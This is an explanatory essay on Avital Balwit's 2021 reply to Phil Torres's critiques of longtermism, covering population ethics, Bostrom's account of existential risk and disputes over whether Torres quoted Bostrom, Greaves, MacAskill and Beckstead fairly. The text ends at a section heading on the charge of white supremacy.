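# Avital Balwit's reply to Phil Torres's case against longtermism

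## What did Torres argue in 2021, and who answered?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of our time. In 2021 Phil Torres, who had once defended the view in a book, published three attacks on it. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, answered two of them on 13 December 2021 in a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Much longtermist work grew out of that movement. Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres and uses "they", replied in January 2022, but their reply stops partway through Balwit's post.

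### The view and its authors

Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021) bases longtermism on three claims: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what we do today can affect how well their lives go. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended a more demanding thesis, strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important choices we face today. A person can accept Balwit's three claims and still think that fighting malaria deserves their money as much as work on the far future does, but that position is much harder to reconcile with strong longtermism.

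An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through a global tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. Balwit takes "potential" to mean primarily the beings who could live in the future, while Torres takes it to mean a technological utopia.

Total utilitarianism also comes up throughout the dispute. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so adding happy lives makes the world better. On this view, a happy life that never begins is a loss, much like one cut short.

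Besides Greaves and MacAskill, Torres writes mainly about three people. Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, helped start effective altruism with MacAskill and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that what matters most is the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years.

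### Three texts in one year

Torres's first attack was a free mini-book, which they announced on the Forum early in 2021 under its title, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* (2021). The title takes up a phrase of Bostrom's, who had written that even the worst catastrophes of the past, the world wars among them, are mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres's thesis is that longtermism could have disastrous consequences if powerful politicians, or even lone actors, took its central claims seriously. In their words it has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". Among the supporting charges:

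- Longtermists resemble millennialist movements, which expect a world full of suffering to give way soon to a perfect one.
- A passage in Beckstead's thesis about saving lives in rich countries supports white supremacy.
- A consistent longtermist would back a nuclear attack on Germany to remove a tiny chance that someone there would build a catastrophic weapon. (The example comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who is himself sympathetic to longtermism.)

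One early commenter on the Forum could not tell whether Torres was criticising longtermism, Bostrom, utilitarianism or any ethics that judges acts by their consequences. Torres replied that the target was "Bostromism", the web of normative claims in Bostrom's work. Its two main ingredients, Torres said, were total utilitarianism and transhumanism, which aims to use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. Torres added that Bostromism had hugely influenced the leading longtermists of the time, which leaves open how many of Bostrom's premises they kept.

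In July 2021 Torres brought the case to general readers in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in the magazine Current Affairs. Torres now led with climate change and rich donors. The essay opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of existential risk research, that climate change will not be an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself without limit. Torres tries to explain how anyone could come to think this, and attributes the view to arithmetic.

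The reasoning starts with the number of people who could exist in the future, which Bostrom estimates at 10²³ biological humans if we colonised our local supercluster of galaxies. Torres asks the reader to choose between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of those 10²³. That percentage is ten billion people, so Torres says a longtermist would choose to benefit them. The reasoning then uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that "only" 10¹⁴ lives are still to come. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a million.

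The multiplication is correct, but nearly all of the million people have not been born. The same cut in risk would save, in expectation, only about eighty of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The comparison therefore persuades only someone who thinks a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, and who trusts expected value when the probabilities are this small. Torres mainly objects to the first assumption. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill forced to toss a coin to choose between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes the tiny cut in risk.

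In the Current Affairs essay, Torres argues that this reasoning makes climate change a lower priority, since Ord puts its chance of causing an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. On Torres's account, it also makes global poverty a lower priority, reduces past atrocities to trivia, and gives comparable ones in the future a "moral excuse". Torres guesses that the view appeals to the very wealthy because it lets them worry less about poverty and warming, and see themselves as morally better people for attending to something bigger. Torres supports this hypothesis about motives with statements by Tallinn, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. It could be true of all three, but that would not affect whether the arithmetic is sound.

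The third text is an essay published in the online magazine Aeon in October 2021. By Balwit's account it is the more comprehensive of the two magazine pieces, and it has the strongest thesis. A MetaFilter thread, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), excerpts the passage in which Torres calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres writes as a former longtermist who had published a book defending the general idea four years earlier. Balwit's chief complaint is that Torres misdescribes longtermism, and given that background, unfamiliarity with the literature is an unlikely reason.

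In Aeon, Torres also gives a more systematic account of "potential", dividing it into transhumanism, expansion into space and a moral view "closely associated" with total utilitarianism. The word "utilitarian" did not appear in the Current Affairs essay. Torres now argues that longtermism is self-defeating. Longtermists want advanced technology to fulfil humanity's potential, but Torres thinks technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to prevent it.

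### Caring about the long term without being a longtermist

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres writes that we ought to care equally about people whenever they exist, and that distance in time is no better a ground for discrimination than distance in space. Torres thinks we should make sacrifices for those who will live with climate change hundreds or thousands of years from now. But Torres rejects the idea that we have a duty to fulfil "our potential" by filling the universe with as many happy beings as it will hold. Their slogan is to care about the long term without being a longtermist.

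In *A Harmful Idea* (2022), the reply to Balwit, Torres compares two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to go off in exactly 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that same time. If both acts cause the same loss of wellbeing, someone who cares only about total wellbeing must judge them equally bad, and anyone prepared to torture Joey to stop the bomb should be prepared to torture Suzy too. Torres finds torturing Suzy monstrous, even granting that Joey may be tortured, because Joey's bomb will kill people who will exist by then, whereas Suzy has no victims. This comes close to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Torres says they know the problems with such views but does not discuss them.

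How far this separates Torres from Balwit depends partly on what "longtermist" means. At the end of her post, Balwit argues that Torres is a longtermist because Torres values the future and wants to avert the large risks to it. Torres partly accepts the label. They write at one point that they would call themselves a longtermist, though not of the sort that could supply reasons to nuke Germany, and at another they give a reason why they are not one. They also call Balwit's definition misleading. It does not mention creating people, but MacAskill, in the source she cites for it, speaks of what to focus on "if we want to do the most good", which Torres takes to include creating additional happy people.

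### Who answered what

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replied first, on 8 March 2021, before either magazine essay had appeared. He answered the mini-book, conceding many of its points against Bostrom but defending Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. Balwit answered the two magazine essays, mainly the one in Aeon, and did not address the mini-book.

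Balwit wrote the reply for people outside effective altruism and longtermism. When a Forum reader asked in the comments why she had spent so much effort on essays that many longtermist researchers thought sloppy, she explained that several such people had asked her about them and she had had no good response to point to. She put the post on the Forum in case others could use it the same way. A former organiser of a local group wrote that members had come with serious concerns after reading Torres, so others needed a response too. The post assumes no knowledge of longtermism, but it assumes that the reader has read Torres's essays and does not summarise them.

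After a short introduction to longtermism, it takes up these subjects in order:

- missing context, where Balwit accuses Torres of selective quotation
- climate change, and whether the disagreement concerns values, facts or terms
- what longtermists mean by "potential"
- catastrophes that fall short of existential ones, and how to choose among causes with limited money
- limiting conditions, or what longtermism can and cannot justify
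- whether longtermism includes transhumanism, expansion into space and total utilitarianism (Balwit answers that it does not, though some longtermists support them)
- technological development, which she thinks longtermists can steer but not stop

Balwit cut three sections for length and offered to share them with anyone who asked. They covered nature, surveillance and preemptive war, and seeking influence. Cutting the one on surveillance and preemptive war leaves a real gap, because the published post has no section answering Torres's objection in Current Affairs that Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive violence and a global surveillance system available as options.

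### Torres's unfinished rejoinder

"A Harmful Idea" appeared on 14 January 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site that many effective altruists read. The Forum's moderators had banned Torres for a year, so Balwit offered to post a link to the reply under her own piece. She did not endorse it, but wrote that it was important to give people a chance to respond.

Torres had planned a short reply, but instead reproduced Balwit's text and inserted comments between her paragraphs and sometimes in the middle of her sentences, as they had done earlier with a chapter by the psychologist Steven Pinker. This lets readers check each objection against Balwit's words. However, the reply has no continuous argument of its own, and it mixes large points about population ethics with small corrections.

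Before the first comment, Torres accuses Balwit of an obvious conflict of interest, writing that she was "defending her boss' views", because Bostrom ran the institute where she worked. Torres argues that agreeing with the critique would have ended her chances of a future post there or of funding. Balwit does not mention her employer in the post, and readers had good reason to want to know. But the conflict is a reason to check her claims, and the most important ones, about what Bostrom and Beckstead wrote before and after the lines Torres quoted, are easy to check. Torres also claimed that Forum posts could win prizes of up to $500 and that this rewarded loyalty to established beliefs, but withdrew the charge in an edit, with an apology, after learning that the prizes had ended.

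Torres's comments cover Balwit's introduction and her sections on quotation and climate change. Near the end of the climate section, Torres says they will soon stop and "tackle the second half of her blog post next week". Torres then continues into the section on potential and stops at Balwit's defence of "existential risk" as a suitably frightening name. The second half does not appear in the post or in the comments under it, so Balwit's later sections on choosing between causes, limits to harm, utilitarianism and technology have no point-by-point answer there.

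## Does longtermism depend on Bostrom's ethics?

If longtermism includes all three parts of what Torres calls "potential" (transhumanism, expansion into space and something close to total utilitarianism), anyone who rejects them should reject longtermism too. If they are only views that Bostrom and some others hold, much of what Torres wrote is a criticism of Bostrom rather than of longtermism. Belfield and Balwit both say that longtermists need not hold these views, but they disagree about how far Bostrom himself can be defended.

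Torres describes this potential most vividly in *Current Affairs*, as subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species and filling the universe with people who live in computer simulations. Torres argues that the study of existential risk came directly out of the transhumanist movement of the 1990s, and that Bostrom's original definition covered any event that would prevent us from creating a posthuman civilisation. The definition was somewhat wider. In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that coined the term, Bostrom describes global risks that would either annihilate humanity or cripple it irreversibly, so that people had far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His transhumanism is more apparent in what he counts as crippling than in the definition itself.

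Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, including extinction and "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Maturity means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, at which a civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious digital minds. Torres points out that this classification puts a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve in the same category as 800 million years of great lives at roughly today's level of technology. Torres is right about the classification, although Bostrom adds that a catastrophe in his sense need not be bad all things considered.

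### What Belfield concedes

Belfield accepts a good deal of this. He thinks many of the criticisms of Bostrom succeed, that Bostrom holds a number of unusual ethical views, and that his early papers may have been too fond of contrarian framing. But Belfield argues that later longtermists have rebuilt the view without the assumptions that Torres attacks. He mainly has Ord in mind, along with Greaves and MacAskill. (He is not simply defending Ord, whose ranking of climate change, nuclear weapons and the collapse of civilisation he rejects.)

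Belfield grants that utilitarianism's total view strongly supports longtermism but denies that longtermism needs it. Ord also appeals to conservatism, obligations to the past and virtue ethics. But a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that Ord's reasons amounted to a mixture of classical utilitarianism and "ideal goods", things like knowledge or beauty that some philosophers value apart from anyone's happiness. He also thought that Ord had not fully explained why the end of humanity should matter to people living now.

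The distinction between an older and a newer longtermism is also less clear than Belfield suggests. Bostrom made a pluralist case seven years before Ord's book came out. He assumes for simplicity that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not it has already begun, but he says one could relax these assumptions. He also considers other outlooks, quoting the philosopher Robert Adams, for whom the future of humanity is a vast shared project that deserves our loyalty. He suggests that we may be custodians of what our ancestors left us, and that a believer might expect God to be displeased if we destroyed his creation.

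However, Bostrom also warns that moral theories may differ substantially on how bad an existential catastrophe would be. He cites James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humankind goes extinct, provided it is not too soon. Ord's pluralism faces this problem too. A duty to our ancestors can make it wrong to let humanity die out, but it does not obviously make preventing extinction more important than everything else we could do.

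Belfield's answer on simulated people is stronger. He agrees that it is unusual to want a future full of them, or to think that they would count morally, but says the argument works without them. Bostrom's estimates support this. In his most modest one, the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives a hundred years, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100, or 10¹⁶ lives, compared with 10⁵² lives of ordinary length in his estimate with digital minds. Even 200,000 more years with eight billion people living eighty years each would add up to 20 trillion lives, and Ord dedicates *The Precipice* (2020) to "the trillions to come". But leaving out the simulations only makes the number smaller, which won't persuade someone who thinks that we owe nothing to people who may never exist.

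Belfield's best argument concerns transhumanism and space. Ord defines an existential risk in terms of humanity's long-term potential, not technological maturity, and leaves the decision about how to use that potential to a later period. *What is existential security*, a Forum post made up mostly of passages from Ord's book, describes his strategy in three phases. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there, then works out its values in the Long Reflection, and finally sets about achieving its potential. Belfield says that supporters of the Long Reflection would put off enhancing human beings or settling much of space until it was over. If humanity then decided to stay human and stay on Earth, longtermists would not necessarily see this as a loss of potential, but as one choice about how to use it. This departs from Bostrom's view that a humanity that never reached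 technological maturity would have stagnated, however content it was.

Torres calls the Long Reflection "truly one of the silliest ideas I've come across", but gives no reason. An obvious practical objection is that everyone would have to hold off for as long as the reflection lasted, and neither Belfield nor Balwit explains who would restrain a country or company that wanted to start early. Balwit admits that the idea is idealised and may never happen.

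Longtermists also have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether to define it as a loss of expected value or as a loss of potential. Calculating expected value requires a view about which futures are better, so the first definition reintroduces the dispute over population ethics. The second can postpone that dispute, but someone still has to judge whether a lost possibility was worth having.

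### Is it only about keeping the choice open?

Balwit concedes much less to Torres. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, she calls transhumanism a fringe view among longtermists. She defends its basic form as an extension of medicine, arguing that if it is good to cure disease and lengthen life, it may be good to go further. Torres had mentioned the link between transhumanism and eugenics. Balwit replies that researchers have also run medical trials on prisoners of war, and nobody thinks this discredits everyone who supports medical trials. She also says that settlements on other planets could protect against some existential risks and let people try new political systems, but that we do not have to decide today whether to build them.

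Balwit says longtermists agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want. They want to avoid extinction and lock-in, a state of the world that later generations cannot undo. Torres had quoted Bostrom and Ord to show that they regard becoming posthuman as part of our potential. Balwit answers that Bostrom objects to the "permanent foreclosure" of such a change and Ord to "forever preserving humanity as it is now". On her reading, both oppose lock-in and want future people to be free to choose, without being forced to become anything.

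Balwit is right about the sentence from Bostrom. Just before it, he says that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants change so much that they are no longer *Homo sapiens*, and that this could be very desirable depending on what they become. He adds only that permanently closing off the possibility "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Other parts of the paper also support her. Bostrom counts a civilisation as technologically mature even if it doesn't use its technologies, as long as it could easily develop and deploy them. He also writes that we may not yet be able to imagine the best ends of our journey, and should therefore preserve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

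But Bostrom's paper as a whole requires more than an open choice. He describes an existential risk in one place as the destruction of our potential for desirable development and in another as the permanent and drastic failure to *realise* it. People who were always free to change but never did might well fit the second description, though not the first. His category of permanent stagnation also has no exception for people who choose to stop. Torres imagines a world that gives up dangerous technology and lives in "wonderful little green communities", where everyone owns a kitten and watches the sunset for the rest of the Earth's history. As long as later generations could change course, Balwit's account of potential gives her no reason to call this a catastrophe, and she says that some longtermists would be content with a flourishing humanity that never left the Earth. Under Bostrom's scheme,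 these people have suffered an existential catastrophe if they never reach technological maturity. A person could therefore hold the longtermism Balwit describes without being a transhumanist, but it is closer to Belfield's reading of Ord than to Bostrom.

### Jack, who was never born

The underlying disagreement between Torres and Balwit is about whether it is bad if people who could have existed never do. Balwit asks the reader to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. Many would grieve because they had wanted children, but she thinks there would also be "some additional badness" because eventually nobody would be around to laugh at a joke, listen to music or see the beauty of nature. When she says that potential is not abstract, she means that it refers to the billions who would have lived.

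Torres answers that there would be no additional badness. Their example is Jack, who could have been born two decades ago but never will be, because the egg and sperm that would have made him no longer exist. Nobody mourns Jack, and he is not suffering, since he does not exist. Torres puts the death of a best friend "in an entirely different universe" from Jack never being born. Torres also turns Balwit's word against her, asking what could be more abstract than a person who is a figment of our imagination.

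On the total view, it was a loss that Jack was never born if his life would have been happy, and universal sterility would be among the worst things that could happen. On a person-affecting view, it was bad for nobody that Jack was never born, and sterility would be bad only for the people already alive.

Both Bostrom and Balwit use a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the second would kill another 80 million. Someone who counts only those deaths will think the step from peace to the first war is much worse than the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was very much worse, because it would also end the rest of human history.

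The total view implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. In Aeon, Torres tries to discredit the total view by comparing imaginary populations. Balwit replies that we will never face such a choice, and that every view in population ethics has highly counterintuitive implications. If she is right, one strange implication is not enough to refute the total view, but the total view could still be wrong. A commenter on her post added that people differ in what they find counterintuitive, and that the total view could also favour restrictions on contraception and abortion.

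Person-affecting views have their own difficulty, the non-identity problem. A large climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough generations it changes who exists. The people living with a ruined climate would not have been born under a better policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the worse policy has made none of them worse off. This is awkward for Torres, who wants us to make sacrifices for people who will live with climate change in the distant future but does not address the problem in the reply.

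In an endnote, Balwit tries to strengthen the intuition with two more examples, an asteroid due in 200 years and nuclear waste that will outlast several generations. These do not help her much, because both would harm people alive at the time, so Torres can object to them and still feel nothing for Jack. Sterility is the better test because there would be no future people to harm.

Even so, Torres's example of Jack shows only that we do not grieve for particular people who were never born. A person could accept that and still regret human extinction because, as Adams says, it would end the sciences, arts and traditions that people have carried on for thousands of years. This reason to care about extinction does not assume that Jack lost anything, but it also does not support multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by a probability.

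### Longtermism without the total view

In the comments on Balwit's post, David Mathers was not defending Torres's essays as a whole, but he argued that one of their objections is very strong. The objection is that saving someone's life is "just obviously more important" than creating a new person. He suspected that longtermists overlooked it because they were bored with it and because Torres's tone was so obnoxious.

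Another commenter replied that longtermism does not require total utilitarianism, and later gave two ways to be a longtermist without it. The first is to hold a "wide" person-affecting view, on which we can compare how well people fare in different futures even if those futures contain different people. Someone who holds this view can care a great deal about the far future, provided that people will exist for a long time whatever we do and that we can make their lives predictably better. The second starts from uncertainty about ethics. On some theories of how to act under such uncertainty, a person who doubts the total view can still act on it because so much is at stake if it is true.

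These are real alternatives, but neither is quite sufficient. The wide view gives a strong reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, which would make life worse for whoever lived under it, but much less reason to prevent extinction, after which nobody would be alive. The argument from uncertainty does support preventing extinction, but only by relying on the enormous value the total view places on future lives, so anyone who gives that view no weight can ignore the argument.

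A third participant raised much the same difficulty. This commenter expected that most longtermists give priority to reducing extinction risk, and that the most popular defences appeal to the value of the lives that would be lost, whether or not one adds them up exactly as the total view does. Mathers's objection therefore applies to many people who are not total utilitarians. Balwit mentions another defence, that extinction is likely enough in the next few decades to be worth preventing for the sake of people alive today. The commenter's answer to arguments of this kind is that someone moved mainly by the deaths of people alive today only shares a priority with longtermists. Two other reasons for preventing extinction are that our descendants might help others elsewhere in the universe, or might take the place of populations that would be worse off. But the commenter doubted that reducing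 extinction risk was the best way to do either, since a surviving humanity might also cause suffering on a vast scale.

Torres quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who told an effective altruism conference that the case for the long-term future is simplest for "a hedonistic total utilitarian". Torres adds that the trillions of people not yet born don't matter to a contractualist like T. M. Scanlon, who asks what principles people could justify to one another. Balwit is right that longtermism, as she defines it, does not entail the total view, and she says that neither she nor Bostrom is a utilitarian. But the usual argument for making the prevention of extinction the top priority does depend on counting lives that never begin as a loss.

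### Can longtermists stop technology, or only steer it?

Torres argues that longtermism is self-defeating because longtermists fear extinction yet want more technology, which they accept is the main source of the risk. Bostrom thinks that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts are extremely unlikely to wipe us out in the next century, and that most of the risk comes from technologies we have yet to invent. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity's power has grown exponentially over the past few centuries without a matching growth in wisdom. Torres puts the present risk of extinction at perhaps 15 to 25 percent a century, compared with almost nothing two hundred years ago.

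Belfield and Balwit both answer with differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease, and slowing down dangerous ones, such as experiments that make pathogens more infectious. Belfield assumes that nobody can stop technological development as a whole, but he accepts that one may reasonably question this. Balwit is firmer, and thinks a wholesale pause or reversal is deeply implausible "short of a disaster". She thinks that if longtermists campaigned for one, they would probably lose their chance to make technology safer, for instance by working with the safety teams at AI companies. She also says that many longtermists would slow technological development if they could.

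That answers the charge for Balwit's own view, since she objects to stopping only on practical grounds. Bostrom objects further, comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air that has to keep climbing, because hovering would save fuel but the rocket would crash when the fuel ran out. He accepts that some technologies could be fatal if they arrive before we have enough insight and coordination, and that the shortest path may not be the safest, so he can support delay. But he could not accept a permanent halt even if every government agreed to one, and on this point Torres's criticism of him stands.

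## Did Torres quote longtermist authors fairly?

Most readers of Torres's magazine essays read Bostrom, Greaves, MacAskill and Beckstead only in short quotations. Balwit thinks this is why longtermism looks so much worse in the essays than in her own account. She accuses Torres of selective quotation and tells readers not to take the most surprising lines at face value. Torres replies that the lines surprise people only because few have read Bostrom closely, and that they have surprised even some of Bostrom's own colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Torres adds that Balwit ignores many other damaging quotations. In *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad cited three replies to Torres as examples of effective altruists engaging well with critics, but he did not judge whether the quotations were fair.

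A quotation can mislead even when the criticism it supports is sound, so whether Torres misled readers is a separate question from whether the criticism still holds with the context restored.

### What Torres left out of Bostrom

In Current Affairs, Torres writes that in "Bostrom's longtermist framework" reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. The phrase comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper on how many potential lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space. Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Torres starts quoting just after those words. Torres uses an ellipsis later in the quotation, but only to drop "consequently". Writers don't normally mark words dropped from the start of a sentence, so readers of the essay have no sign that a condition is missing.

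The condition matters because Bostrom reaches a different conclusion without it, for someone with a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today is likely to benefit much from settling space, the loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the roughly six billion people then living. Bostrom puts that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. For such a person, he says, reducing existential risk is very important "but not completely dominating", and there is no easy answer about which cause to support. If some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, he thinks this person should care a great deal about safety, but also about speed. The Current Affairs essay never mentions utilitarianism, so its readers could not have inferred the condition.

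Torres answers that the target is the view Bostrom sets out, not Bostrom himself, and that the philosopher Peter Singer also writes about "Bostrom's view". That is a fair reason to criticise an argument whose author may not fully believe it, but it doesn't justify hiding what the argument assumes.

Still, Torres could have made nearly the same criticism without the omission. In the same paper, Bostrom argued that not only utilitarians but anyone who adds up welfare across people and doesn't discount the future should object to the waste, as should people with somewhat looser views. Ten years later, he wrote in his paper on existential risk as a global priority that reducing this risk should be a dominant consideration whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He called this a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends, but he did not restrict it to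 utilitarians. An earlier draft by Bostrom (2011), *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, had a bolder title, though its abstract offered the rule as a guide "for utilitarian concerns".

Bostrom also writes in the 2013 paper that altruism is too scarce to "fritter" away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". His advice depends on existential safety doing vastly more good than the alternatives, not on the reader being a utilitarian. He doesn't name work on global poverty as one of the feel-good projects. Singer and Torres both conclude that it is one, and it is hard to see how Bostrom could avoid that conclusion if the comparison comes out as he expects.

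Balwit also says that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results), and she cites three of his papers. Torres says that Bostrom doesn't appear to say this in any of them. One paper is about the problems an infinite universe creates for theories that add up value, another is about a mugger who exploits his victim's faith in expected value, and the third is about human dignity and enhancement. A consequentialist could have written all three, so they are weak evidence for Balwit's claim. She didn't need the claim, since the missing words were enough to make her point.

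Her next example is from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which separates disasters by whether humanity could recover from them. Bostrom calls a collapse of global civilisation that left people able to rebuild "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres ends the quotation there and leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe is different in kind, but that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes".

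Torres should have included that sentence, because without it Bostrom sounds flippant about billions of deaths. But it supports less than Balwit claims. She leaves out Bostrom's "perhaps" when she reports that he suggests we should regard both catastrophes as unimaginably bad, and she concludes that the lesser one does not shrink in importance. In a note to the same sentence, Bostrom says that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than the death of 99 percent of humanity depends on one's theory of value. He then refers readers to Parfit and to his own work, including *Astronomical Waste*. Torres says that "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thinking. That is about right as far as priorities go, because someone can regard both outcomes as unimaginably bad and still put all the money into preventing one of them.

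Balwit does not discuss another passage that Torres takes from the same paper, though it is a better example for her than the massacre line. In Current Affairs, Torres argues that for a longtermist the suffering from climate change will pale beside the value of a colonised universe, and says that Bostrom "makes this point in terms of economic growth". Bostrom's point is much narrower. He takes an estimate, from a review for the British government, that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent cut of 5 to 20 percent in consumption per person. He calls this a huge harm, then notes that world output per person rose by about 860 percent over the twentieth century. If that growth were repeated, a 20 percent cut would leave people about 7.7 times as rich as before instead of 9.6 times. The calculation doesn't involve colonising space. One could object that an average doesn't show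 who starves, but Torres doesn't raise this objection. Torres also doesn't mention that Bostrom says the climate forecasts might well justify a range of measures to limit warming.

### A sentence that Greaves and MacAskill removed

Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill accurately and at some length. In an early version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the two philosophers wrote that when we evaluate actions we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". Balwit complains that Torres omits the assumptions stated around such lines. She says Greaves and MacAskill first work out what follows from versions of total utilitarianism, and only afterwards ask what follows without it. Torres answers that they are criticising the case for longtermism, which the paper makes.

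The paper's structure supports both sides. Greaves and MacAskill begin by assuming the total view and ranking actions by expected value. They then argue that their conclusion still holds if we are averse to risk or give extra weight to the worst off. They also consider person-affecting views, which weaken the case for preventing extinction but not necessarily the case for improving later lives. In the revised version, they add that we *ought* to choose options that are close to best for the far future, at least where the stakes are high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the sacrifice required of us is modest. So Balwit is right that the paper argues from particular assumptions. But Greaves and MacAskill want readers who reject total utilitarianism to accept the conclusion too, so it is reasonable for Torres to treat that conclusion as theirs.

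The sentence about the first 100 years was out of date by the time of the Current Affairs essay. In a Forum thread on the essay, *Phil Torres’ article*, a reader who broadly agreed with longtermism called this framing a far greater risk to effective altruism's reputation than the movement's old emphasis on taking well-paid jobs in order to donate, and urged Greaves and MacAskill to revise the paper. Another commenter replied that they already had, and that the sentence was gone. Elsewhere in the Current Affairs essay, Torres cites "a 2021 paper" by Greaves and MacAskill for a different figure, so Torres had apparently seen the newer version but did not tell readers that they had dropped the line.

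That is a real fault, but authors can remove a sentence and still hold the idea behind it. Strong longtermism is about the most important choices we face, and for those choices "tie-breakers" is still a blunt description of the role left to short-run effects. The old sentence was about evaluating actions in general, and readers of the essay might wrongly think Greaves and MacAskill still defend that wider claim.

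Not every complaint in the thread is justified. Torres quotes Tallinn's remark about a runaway scenario and then asks why Tallinn thinks climate change isn't an existential risk. The question is a fair, if slightly loose, summary of the remark, because Torres explains what a runaway scenario is and says that scientists think it unlikely. One commenter objected that Torres could equally well have reported that Tallinn finds climate change "very plausibly an existential risk", but Tallinn's words do not support that. Häggström also objected in the thread to how Torres used his work, saying that it made him look like an opponent of longtermism.

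### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Balwit calls Torres's use of Beckstead's thesis "particularly egregious", but this is the most complete of the disputed quotations in Torres's Current Affairs essay. Beckstead says that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich countries, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He says that saving a life is about equally important in either place by ordinary humanitarian standards, but that it now seems more plausible to him that saving one in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal. Balwit objects that Torres relies on three sentences from a 198-page thesis. Torres prints five in this essay, though one is just the word "Why?", and they include the qualification that Balwit accuses Torres of neglecting.

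Beckstead uses "ripple effects" to mean what follows from a person's survival, such as the things they go on to make or discover and what later generations build on them. In his thesis he counts such effects over millions of years or more, so they can easily outweigh the direct benefit to the person. "Other things being equal" means he is comparing one life with one life, at the same cost. In reality the costs are very different. Suppose the money needed to save one person in a rich country would save a hundred in a poor one. A donor who accepted everything in the passage should still give to the poor country, unless ripple effects made the life in the rich country more than a hundred times as important to save, which Beckstead does not claim in the passage.

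The problem is how Torres introduces the passage in Current Affairs, writing that Beckstead thinks "we should actually care more about people in rich countries than poor countries". Balwit replies that Beckstead gives all these lives the same intrinsic value and is comparing only the further effects of saving them. Torres denies having meant otherwise, but few readers would have understood "care more about people" that way.

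Torres then names Greaves as another longtermist who has "explicitly endorsed this view". Torres cites an interview in which she says there is a clear place for transferring resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that for someone trying to do the most good "something else may be better still". She does not compare lives in rich countries with lives in poor ones. This is the worst use of a source in the essay, because the quotation does not support the claim at all.

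Longtermists disagree about whether the rest of Beckstead's thesis changes the meaning of the passage. In the comments on Belfield's reply, one admirer of the thesis looked up the surrounding pages and found they made no significant difference. Another commenter pointed out that Beckstead had set aside several questions earlier in the thesis, including how much the present generation should have to sacrifice and how shaping the far future compares with demands of justice. This counts against a further claim in Torres's reply, that Beckstead would apparently turn a runaway trolley onto a living person so that five merely possible people could be born. Someone may think a possible life is worth as much as an actual one and still deny that we may kill to create it.

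### The charge of white supremacy

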